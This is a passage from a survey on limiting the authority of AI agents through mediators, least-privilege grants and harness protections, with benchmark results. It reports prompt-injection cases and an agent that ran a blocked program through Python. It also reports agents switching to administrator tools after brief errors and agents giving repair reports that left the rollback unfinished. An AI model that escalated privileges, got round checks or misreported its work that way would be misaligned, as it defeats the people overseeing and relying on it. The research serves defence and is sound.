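The discussion so far has assumed that the mediator knows in advance which resources exist. But an agent that creates a cloud server, opens an account or hires another agent obtains something that no grant described when the task began. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The payment is correct, the price is within budget and the receipt matches the order, but the server comes with an administrator's credential that gives the agent far more authority than anyone intended.

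Checks on the transaction alone provably cannot always distinguish safe purchases from dangerous ones. If two purchases leave identical records but one delivers a safe server and the other a dangerous one, a mediator that checks only the records must treat them alike. It will either admit the dangerous server or reject the safe one. Avoiding both errors requires either inspecting what the provider delivered or having a reliable upper limit on what it could have delivered.

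Money is also a poor measure of authority. An agent could enrol four workers when the task allows one, without spending anything. A refund restores the budget, but the credential the agent bought may still work. Zhu and Wang keep the resource on record until the provider confirms that it has been destroyed or something permanently blocks its use.

Their design separates receiving a resource from being able to use it. The broker first authorises the purchase and reserves any money it needs. It then sends the order and quarantines whatever comes back, so the agent cannot reach it. Next, a resolver queries the provider for what the resource can do: which role it has, which networks it can reach, and whether it can create further accounts. If an answer is missing, the resolver uses the worst case the provider's rules permit, or leaves the resource in quarantine if it has no such limit to use.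 The broker activates the resource only if its real powers, combined with everything already active, stay within the original grant. The agent then receives a handle.

### Checking again at the moment of effect

An approval can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose a mediator approves a change at 10:00, a manager withdraws the permission at 10:01, and the change reaches the database at 10:02. The decision was correct when the mediator made it, but the effect is unauthorised. The resource may also change, for example if someone attaches a more powerful role to a server after the resolver has inspected it.

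Zhu and Wang therefore repeat the check when the effect occurs. The broker issues a permit for one exact action, with a fixed target, recipient, purpose and data. The component that carries out the action must, in a single indivisible step, confirm that the permit still matches current conditions, mark it as used and make the change. If one program checks the permit and then calls another to act, the permission can still change between the check and the action. The receiving service can prevent this by redeeming the permit itself, but an ordinary API that accepts a credential and a request cannot.

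Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, tested the repeated check on agents that publish their work. In 24 runs, they changed someone's permissions while a call was in progress. The check blocked publication in the 12 runs where the change was relevant to it and allowed publication in the 12 where it was not. Three different implementations behaved this way, so the protection comes from the repeated check rather than one product's design.

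They also removed parts of the mechanism to see what would fail. One part is a counter that goes up whenever a permission changes, so that a permission withdrawn and later restored is not mistaken for one that was valid throughout. Without the counter, 6 of 120 simulated cases ended in an unauthorised effect. When approvals could be reused, repeated requests led to 12 such cases.

If the reply to a payment request is lost, the mediator cannot determine whether the payment went through, and sending the request again may charge the customer twice. Agent libOS records the intended action before it contacts the outside service. If the system then crashes, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request automatically. Li, Xu and colleagues give each effect a unique key, which the receiving service accepts only once. The mediator can then check whether the effect exists before trying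 again.

Zhu and Wang's proof that no effect escapes the grant depends on eleven assumptions. Every purchase, returned resource and later use must pass through the broker. The broker's rules must be correct and always produce an answer, and its database must save each decision completely or not at all. Grants and provider records must be impossible to forge, evidence about budgets must be reliable, and revocations must be visible immediately. The resolver must never underestimate a resource, and different names for one account must resolve to the same owner. Finally, the provider must be able to report how an interrupted order ended, and the final check and the effect must be inseparable.

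The last assumption is hard to meet even in a demonstration. Zhu and Wang tested their broker with Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised container to start. But the broker used up the permit just before it sent Docker the start command, and Docker keeps its own records, so the two did not happen as a single step. Zhu and Wang therefore claim only that the broker controls which commands it sends. The test involved no language model or cloud provider.

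### Where to place the check

A check can run in the tool the agent calls, in the operating system, on the network or in the service that holds the data. Each place gives it different information about the action.

| Place | What a check there can distinguish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | The named operation and its arguments | The same effect by another route |
| Operating system | Which files, programs and connections a process uses | What a request means inside a permitted connection |
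| Network | Where a connection goes, and its content if a relay can read it | Local damage, and misuse of a permitted destination |
| Target service | The real object and operation, whatever route the request took | The agent's task, and distinctions its permissions do not offer |

The tool interface is the easiest place to express a task's limits, because a tool's name can fix what a request means. A tool called "delete customer" with a customer number as its argument deletes one customer. A shell takes a whole program as its argument, so permission to use it is permission to do whatever a program can do with the files, credentials and connections it can reach. Removing the deletion tool makes no difference if a script can send the same request. Searching commands for forbidden words doesn't solve the problem either, because a command may simply run a script the agent wrote earlier.

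A single program can be almost as general as a shell. Git can start other programs through settings and scripts stored in a repository, so a harness that accepts any Git command may allow far more than version control. Zhang's runtime instead gives the model separate operations, such as inspecting changes or creating a branch, none of which accepts free-form Git arguments. But Zhang concedes that an agent allowed to run another program could use it to call Git with the user's full authority. For the same reason, Zhu and Wang's guarantee does not cover general shells or direct network access.

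Zhang also used the same 33 scripted tasks to compare checks in a tool's outer layer, or wrapper, with checks at the operation that touches the resource. With a simple wrapper, 20 of the 29 effects that took place were unauthorised. With a wrapper that asked for confirmation, 20 of 64 were unauthorised, and with the full runtime, none of 119 were. The results illustrate how an action can avoid a check that is on only one route to the resource. They don't measure how commercial harnesses perform, because no model chose the actions and Zhang made the wrappers deliberately simple.

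An operator can let an agent keep its shell and still restrict the shell's effects. The operating system confines the shell to a workspace without live credentials, and a network rule lets it connect only to the mediator. The agent can then run any program, but it can change a live system only by sending the mediator a typed request. Tran-Truong and colleagues make such a network rule a condition of their guarantee, because a worker that can open its own connections can bypass the mediator.

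The target service provides a second line of defence because it checks all requests, including those that bypass the mediator. How well this works depends on the permissions the service offers. Zhu and Wang note that Amazon's cloud separates permission to launch a server from permission to give that server a particular role, so an agent can have the first without the second. Where a service's permissions are too coarse, as Railway's were, a mediator can hold the broad token and let the agent only add or remove a domain.

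### Protecting the mediator itself

These arrangements fail if the agent can change the mediator that enforces them. The mediator's code and policy must both be out of the agent's reach. The code includes the libraries it loads and its startup settings, and the policy covers the templates for root grants, the labels and the lists of permitted sinks. If the mediator loads its rules from a repository that a coding agent maintains, and changes there go live automatically, an ordinary edit can widen the agent's permissions without any attack. Rule changes therefore need approval from someone the agent cannot impersonate.

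The mediator's keys need protection from reading as well as writing. They include the credentials for live systems and any key that signs grants or log entries. An agent that copies a database password can bypass the mediator, and one that obtains a signing key may be able to forge its own grants.

Separate programs on one machine do not always provide this protection. CapSeal depends on the operating system to keep the agent's process apart from the broker's. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with administrator rights, who could read the broker's memory or replace its program, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that runs as administrator on the same machine. They suggest moving the broker's sensitive parts into protected hardware. An operator can also run the broker on another machine that the agent has no right to administer. Agent libOS has a similar limit, because the local tool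 servers it starts run as ordinary programs under the host's account. The runtime checks requests to these servers but doesn't confine what their code does.

The log matters most after something has gone wrong, when an intruder also has the most reason to alter it. CapSeal links its log entries cryptographically, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could still recompute the links, unless the entries carry signatures the intruder cannot forge or someone has kept an earlier checksum elsewhere. CapSeal makes signatures optional, and its prototype does not publish checksums outside the system. Zhang acknowledges that a database administrator can also alter Agent libOS's records. It is safer to send each entry to a separate account where the mediator can add records but not change or delete them.

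## How is the least authority a task needs worked out?

A mediator enforces whatever grant it receives, so someone has to decide how narrow the grant should be. For an ordinary program, a developer can usually do this by reading the code. A nightly export job, for example, reads the same database and writes to the same folder every time it runs. But an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list its steps in advance.

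*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers keep code in projects called repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A permanent grant that covers all three tasks gives the assistant more access than any one of them needs.

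Fixed programs often hold too much authority as well. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. The steps of those workflows are at least written down, so an owner could work out how to narrow their permissions.

### Five places to narrow a grant

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget.

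The first level is which tools the agent can see. It needs tools to search, read, draft and send, but none to delete. The second level, invocation, is whether the current step needs the tool. The agent doesn't need to send anything while it is still looking for Dana's message.

The third level covers arguments, such as the recipient, the file path or the amount of money. This is the only level at which a grant can allow the reply to Dana but block the same text sent to a stranger. The fourth level covers the data a tool returns. A search could give the model only Dana's message, with any account numbers removed, instead of the whole inbox. The last level covers delegation. If the agent asks a second agent to check the budget figures, the second agent needs the figures but doesn't need access to mail.

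An agent can satisfy all five and still learn too much. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, location history, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. They suggest tracking where information came from and limiting how much an agent may query, but describe these as directions for research.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a user with 50 repositories asks an agent to fix a failing build in one of them, and the work takes ten steps. The agent reads the build log, some issues and the code in steps 1 to 7, writes the fix in step 8, and checks the result and reports back in steps 9 and 10. One unit of exposure is one repository that the agent could change during one step.

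| Grant of write access | Repositories | Steps | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, all repositories | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Only in step 8, all repositories | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Standing, the broken repository | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Only in step 8, the broken repository | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Limiting when the grant is active reduces exposure tenfold, and limiting it to a named repository reduces exposure fiftyfold. An operator who can apply only one limit should choose the repository limit in this case.

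The timing of the grant still matters for honest mistakes. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of attempting a wrong write at each of the ten steps, a standing grant lets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a grant that covers only step 8.

Prompt injection reduces this advantage. A hidden instruction in an issue the agent reads in step 2 can stay in the model's context until step 8, when the agent gets write access. The per-step grant then confines the damage to one repository, and only a limit on arguments, such as which files the agent may change, can reduce it further.

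Someone also has to know that step 8 is the one that needs write access. Researchers and companies have proposed four sources for that knowledge: an administrator, a model that reads the user's request, the tools' interfaces, and the chain of steps leading to the goal.

### Policies written by an administrator

*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design published by the network company Cloudflare, has an administrator write a template for each kind of task. One template might let a reconciliation task read three named tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system keeps only the permissions that both the person who started the task and the agent service already hold, then applies the data owner's rules. The resulting permissions are the ceiling for that run, and the system denies everything else.

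The number of templates depends on how many kinds of task there are, not how many runs, so templates suit routine work. They suit a general assistant less well, because users will ask for things no template covers. A template that grants too little authority makes tasks fail, but one that grants too much can go unnoticed through thousands of runs.

### Policies derived from the user's request

*Progent* (2025) describes a system whose rules allow or forbid tool calls according to the tool and its arguments. People can write the rules by hand, or a language model can write them for each request. The model receives the request and the list of tools, picks the relevant tools and restricts their arguments. After a tool call, it rewrites these limits if it judges that the result should change them. An agent that must pay the latest invoice, for example, can't get the supplier's account number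 until it opens the invoice.

The updates make the policy flexible, but they also let outside text influence it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile instructions in a tool result may cause the update to loosen the limits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe Progent as narrowing a policy automatically and widening it only with approval. That would prevent this, provided the person approving checks the agent's request closely.

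*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that derives the policy from the request alone. OAuth is the standard that lets outside software act for a user on a website. It can give an agent permission to make transfers, but the permission doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. Under PAuth, each server in a task has its own language model translate the request into the exact calls that server should expect.

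Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's server derives a formula in which the recipient is the user's Citi account and the amount is the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. The user is asked about a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else.

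In tests on five groups of simulated services, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed arguments, substituted tools or skipped conditions. Twenty-six of the tasks needed at least five tool calls, each of which the user would otherwise have had to inspect. Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves by extending an existing one. They assumed that every request was unambiguous, so the results show that PAuth can be exact under that condition.

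When the translation is wrong, PAuth usually asks the user, because it refuses any call it does not expect. Sharma and colleagues argue that errors will "overwhelmingly" be harmless in this way. A plausible but wrong formula would still authorise the wrong payment without asking the user. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated request may produce a broader policy than the user intended. PAuth is also hard to apply to the failing build, because the right edit depends on what the agent finds, so no formula can specify it in advance.

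### Policies inferred from the tools

AgenTRIM and MiniScope start from the tools instead of the request. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM as working in two stages. Before deployment, it reconstructs and verifies what each tool's interface actually does. While the agent works, it filters the tools at every step and checks each call against the current state of the task. Its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks with planted attacks. MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy, so that a task that only needs to read a calendar doesn't have to receive the permission that also allows changes to it.

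This approach can reuse its analysis of a tool for every task, but it depends on the interface accurately describing what the tool does. For example, a Prisma planning command emptied a live database, and a classifier that relied on names would probably have rated that command harmless. AgenTRIM's verification stage is a sensible response to this problem. An interface also can't show what the user wants, so another source still has to supply the tool's arguments.

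### Authority granted when a step needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents risk-aware causal gating, a method that hides a risky tool until the task reaches the step that needs it. Someone first describes each tool by the facts it requires and produces, its risk and any approval it needs. At each step, the system searches for a chain of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that chain.

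If several chains reach the goal, the system picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk. With λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the system will take up to seven extra low-risk steps to avoid it. If the next tool is risky and lacks the approval it needs, the system hides it and offers the least risky tool that can get that approval. In the email example, the sending tool appears only after an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted tool can get the approval, the system stops and asks for help.

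Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could carry out.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best matches for the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Next link in the chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

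The agent completed every legitimate task in all four conditions. The second row shows that a short tool list isn't necessarily safe, because ten relevant tools were enough for every attack. Seven commercial and open models then replaced the scripted agent, and all produced the same 25% and 0% in the last two conditions. These figures follow from how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark, in which 20 of the 80 attacked tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. They confirm that an agent can't call a tool the harness withholds, but they don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

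The method can fail in three ways. With λ = 0.5, the system chose short, dangerous routes that its own gate then blocked, and half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. When attackers could forge approvals, 25% of attacks succeeded again. A dangerous tool mislabelled as low-risk needs no approval. The benchmark also lists reading a file as the step that establishes approval to delete it. Unless that step consults the user, it shows only that the agent has read the file, not that the user has agreed to its deletion.

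### When the grant leaves the agent a choice

Even a careful policy often permits several tools that can do the same job, so the agent decides how much of its authority to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios across eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could finish the task alone, so the agent never needed a more powerful one.

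The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeded. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

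Failures caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, an agent was enrolling a student in a biology course when the normal tool became briefly unavailable, so it used an administrator's tool that skipped every check. According to Crane, the PocketOS deletion similarly involved switching from a credential that did not work to a more powerful one that did.

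Yang and colleagues tried three remedies, including general safety training and an instruction to prefer the least privilege. The training taught two small models to refuse harmful requests, but their use of excess privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a tool with less privilege for a legitimate one seem to be separate skills. The instruction helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

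Training models specifically on this problem worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The training scenarios were new to the models but followed the same pattern as the test, in which an ordinary tool fails once and then works. Part of the gain may come from learning that pattern, but real tools sometimes stay broken.

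*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tried a simpler remedy on the same scenarios. It added a label to each tool's description giving the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Eight models ran with no help, with the labels, with an instruction to prefer the least privilege, and with both. A fifth condition added irrelevant labels about response times. The table gives results for four of the models.

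| Model | Outcome | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Escalated early | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| | Finished with ordinary tools only | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Escalated early | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| | Finished with ordinary tools only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Escalated early | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
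| | Finished with ordinary tools only | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Escalated early | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| | Finished with ordinary tools only | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The labels halved how often Qwen3.5-397B escalated early, meaning before it had tried all three ordinary tools, but the share of tasks it finished with ordinary tools hardly changed. In most of the remaining cases, the model tried each ordinary tool once, got a temporary error each time and then used a powerful tool. A second call to any of the three would have worked. The instruction told models to retry, which probably explains why it did more than the labels to prevent escalation altogether.

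Irrelevant labels reduced early escalation in none of the eight models and raised it significantly in two, so the content of the labels mattered. The labels didn't have to be exact, since two small models kept most of the benefit when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. An operator whose harness already enforces limits can therefore add labels with little effort. Labels can't replace those limits, because five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks with ordinary tools alone, even in their best condition.

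A low rate of escalation can be misleading, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show. With no help, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem. A user may well prefer that to an administrator's override, even though it leaves the task unfinished.

### What narrow grants cost

Any limit can block something the task needs. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests should report these false refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented. Iyer and Babu report some of these measures. At the better setting, their system caused no false refusals in the benchmark, but the seven models processed about 17% more text per task because obtaining approvals took extra steps.

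The usual remedy for a false refusal is to ask a person, but this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove users were careless, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. But a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one. Silverlock compares this with Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users clicked through it.

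Surapani and colleagues recommend asking the person only about decisions that matter, and showing them the exact operation, its arguments and the material that led the agent to propose it. The person could then allow, refuse, narrow or edit the request. These changes would improve each question, but the system still needs a way to ask fewer.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose to do that by putting a price on authority, in a scheme they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills slowly. The price per minute is

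price = s × total weight of the borrowed permissions

where reading one resource weighs 1, writing to it 3 and administering it 9. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination: untrusted input, private data, and a way to send data out or change things. It is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third at any price. Repeated requests carry a surcharge.

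In one example, an agent that has read public issues is already exposed to untrusted input, so reading a public repository's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in the second element and raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, holds both permissions for another six and then returns them uses 93 units, including the surcharge. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

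In the same example, an agent under attack asks for one private repository after another so it can publish their contents. The budget stops it after eight. Its owner then receives a single request for 22 more, which should look odd from an agent meant to summarise issues. The rule on combinations blocks publication even after the agent has given up access to the private repositories, because their contents may still be in its context.

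All these numbers come from an illustrative simulation. The budget limits how much authority an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent can copy a secret in seconds, and a hijacked agent could spend the whole budget to block legitimate work. The scheme also relies on agents responding to prices. The experiment with labels, an early test of that idea, suggests that a visible price affects the order in which agents try their tools more than which tools they end up using. Nobody has yet tested prices together with an enforced budget.

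Another way to reduce both refusals and questions is to correct the policy between runs. In Silverlock's design, the system compares each template with logs of what agents did. It proposes removing a permission that goes unused through many successful runs. It proposes adding one if the same refusal keeps recurring when work fails, and the task's definition and the resource's owner both support the request. A person decides on each proposal, and any change applies only to future runs.

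The logs need careful interpretation because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission unused for months may be there for a rare recovery. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, who propose a similar review, also note that reasonable additions can slowly recreate the broad grant the operator wanted to avoid.

Silverlock's third proposal, the Trust Ratchet, reduces an agent's authority during a single run. The administrator lists in advance the events that trigger a reduction, such as reading protected data. When one occurs, the harness holds back the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new limits. The agent cannot regain the lost authority during that task, even if a person clicks "approve". If the agent needs it again, someone must authorise a new task that starts in isolation from the first.

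Suppose an agent compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. Because the report is protected, the agent loses its connections to the payment company and to vendor support when the report arrives. It can still read the ledgers and post a summary in a fixed format. If someone has planted a note in a ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, the harness blocks that action, even though the original grant included support cases.

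Causal gating adds authority as a task advances, while the ratchet only takes it away, but an operator can combine them. The template sets the most a run may ever do, the ratchet lowers that limit, and the gate controls how much of the remainder the agent sees at each step. Because the ratchet never restores authority, nobody is asked to approve restoring it, so a tired person can't grant such a request. But this also causes more false refusals. If the build log in the ten-step example counts as protected, and the rule for protected data removes write access to outside services, the agent won't be able to deliver its fix in step 8. The administrator can prevent this only by foreseeing, when writing the template, that an agent might read the log before it writes.

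## How well do mediated harnesses hold up in tests?

Testing whether a mediator works requires running the same tasks with and without it. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead attacked existing harnesses as developers ship them, so their benchmark measures the problem that a mediator has to solve.

HarnessRisk contains 128 cases covering six phases of a harness's work. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a hostile instruction that the agent comes across while working. The user sends three messages. The first sets the context, the second introduces material or changes its status, and the third asks for the final operation. The email, payment and deployment services are simulated, and the agent has no real network access.

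| Phase | Cases | Where the hostile instruction appears | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 22 | Setup guides and templates | Credentials, connections, policies |
| Capability extension | 22 | Descriptions of add-on packages | Installation and permissions |
| Runtime operation | 21 | Emails, web pages, tool results | Routine tool use |
| State persistence | 21 | Profiles and notes | Memory and lasting policy |
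| Action control | 21 | Tickets and messages | Payments, deployments, deletions |
| Incident recovery | 21 | Logs and recovery records | Rollback and revocation |

The researchers ran four models on three open-source harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes) and two more models on OpenClaw only. They ran every case three times for each pairing of model and harness. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged from the transcript and the resulting changes whether the attack had succeeded.

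| Attack success | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | – | – |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. In one case, the model released newly changed credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the same request on Nanobot. This gap can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the researchers ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and left Nanobot and Hermes at the providers' defaults. The three harnesses also differ in their standing instructions, tools and memory. No harness was safest for every model, since Hermes had the lowest attack success rate for MiniMax M3 and the highest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An operator therefore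 has to test the specific combination of model and harness.

A user who checks only whether the job is done would miss most of these failures. The agents completed between 75.0% and 97.6% of the legitimate tasks. On OpenClaw, 59% of runs both finished the user's task and ended unsafely, compared with 43% on Hermes and 38% on Nanobot.

### Why configuration was the weakest phase

On all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often during configuration. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a search index and summarise three policy topics. The file describing the index contains instructions to write an access token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. A safe agent stores only a reference to the token, keeps the narrower sharing setting and still delivers the summary.

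After reading representative runs, Bai and colleagues conclude that attacks on configuration changes work so well because the user did ask for the change and the attack alters just one or two values in it. The same pattern appears in action control, where the user requests a payment and the attacker's text replaces the recipient or the amount.

If the grant allows edits to the configuration file, the mediator would allow the unsafe edit too. It could refuse that edit only if the grant also limited the values of the file's settings, for example by forbidding sharing beyond the project. Somebody has to think of that limit in advance, and a configuration file may have hundreds of settings.

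### Warnings that did not prevent the harm

The judge also recorded whether the agent explicitly identified something as suspicious. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 did so in 92.2% of runs, yet 54.7% of the attacks succeeded. These figures add up to 146.9%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the agent identified something as suspicious and the attack still succeeded. For MiniMax M3 on the same harness, this overlap was at least 29.1%.

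Some of the warnings may have come after the damage, because the judge counted warnings given at any point in the run. Others came early but had no lasting effect. In several cases involving stored memory, the agent first recognised a document as untrustworthy, then saved its contents after the user described it as approved material. The harness had kept no record of the document's origin that could override the user's description.

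Models that gave more warnings tended to suffer fewer successful attacks. The correlation was −0.71 across the 12 combinations of the four shared models and three harnesses, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between models and between harnesses. A warning prevents an action only if the model holds back or the harness blocks the call.

The same gap appeared in the 21 incident recovery cases, which begin with a contaminated system that the agent has to investigate and then repair in a limited way. Agents often found the contamination but left the unsafe token, extension, policy or memory in place. Some wrote a report on the evidence without finishing the rollback or revoking the credential. An operator should therefore check the repaired system and not rely on the agent's account of the repair. None of the nine earlier benchmarks in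 Bai and colleagues' comparison covers incident recovery. They include HarnessAudit, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, which examines complete records of agents' runs for breaches of their limits.

HarnessRisk does not isolate the effect of mediation. The harnesses differ in many ways, and the researchers did not add a mediator to any of them or remove one. A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent failed to reach the relevant tool.

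### Switching one protection on and off

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran GLM-5.2 in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and switched one built-in protection on or off while keeping the other settings fixed. The benchmark has 23 tasks with planted attacks, and they ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times.

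Fixed programs, not a model, checked the results by looking for specific effects, such as a changed file or a secret arriving at a server. The table gives the share of these checks that found the attacker's effect and the share that found the user's work done. One run can involve several checks, so these are not percentages of runs.

| Setting | Attack effects, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
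| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
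| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

Seven of the eight protections reduced attack effects considerably in relative terms. The exception was the filter, which looks for known injection phrases and adds a warning. Most of the planted instructions looked like ordinary steps in the work, so they contained few phrases the filter could match.

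Some of the averages combine very different results from different products. Limits on file locations reduced attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, an open-source harness. But attack effects stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and hardly changed in Qwen Code.

Network isolation prevented a lot of legitimate work because the user's work and the attack both needed the network. In one task, the agent had to download a software package, and installing it triggered a hidden transfer of data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the download and the transfer. A rule that allowed only the package registry might have permitted the download while still blocking the transfer, provided the attacker's server had a different address. Read-only mode also prevented a lot of legitimate work, because many tasks required the agent to change something.

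Making agents safer did not always make them less useful. The agents did slightly more useful work when the list of forbidden commands was switched on, partly because their reports no longer contained a signing key that the attack had tricked them into copying. Treating a project as untrusted reduced useful work only because Gemini CLI would not start in any of the 40 runs. The other four harnesses in that comparison lost no useful work, and their attack effects fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

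Automatic approval is the only setting in the table that removes a check. When it was off, a second model decided on permission requests in place of a person. Codex CLI still showed 81.7% of the attack effects, so either the reviewing model approved harmful calls or the harness never sent them for review. In Claude Code, automatic approval raised attack effects from 43.3% to 100%, while useful work fell slightly.

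Many users don't have these protections switched on. Zhu and colleagues rated 40 harnesses on ten mechanisms (the nine above plus audit logs) and confirmed the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 pairs of harness and mechanism. In 109 of those, the user has to turn it on. For closed-source products, the raters couldn't tell whether the mechanism was present in 69 of 130 pairs, so customers may not be able to find out either.

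### Why blocking an action may not block its outcome

The list of permitted commands failed to prevent half of the attack effects, and one run with Qwen Code, in which complete mediation failed, helps explain why. The planted material described an unauthorised checking program as a required step, although the agent completed the task without it in another run. The harness refused to run the program, but the agent finished its legitimate work and then started the same program through Python, which was on the list.

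Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, describe this problem by starting from outcomes instead of actions. An outcome is a result that matters, such as the deletion of a file outside the project. For each one, they look for the smallest groups of participants who can bring it about together. A participant may be the agent, the user who approves its requests or a model that reviews them. A configuration's system authority is then

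v = number of outcomes that at least one group can bring about ÷ total number of outcomes

If an agent can delete a file with an editing tool, a shell command or a second agent's help, removing the editing tool leaves v unchanged. An outcome becomes unachievable only when every route to it is closed. A second measure, authority separation, is the average number of participants that the achievable outcomes require. Requiring another person's or model's approval for an outcome raises this average only if every route to the outcome needs that approval.

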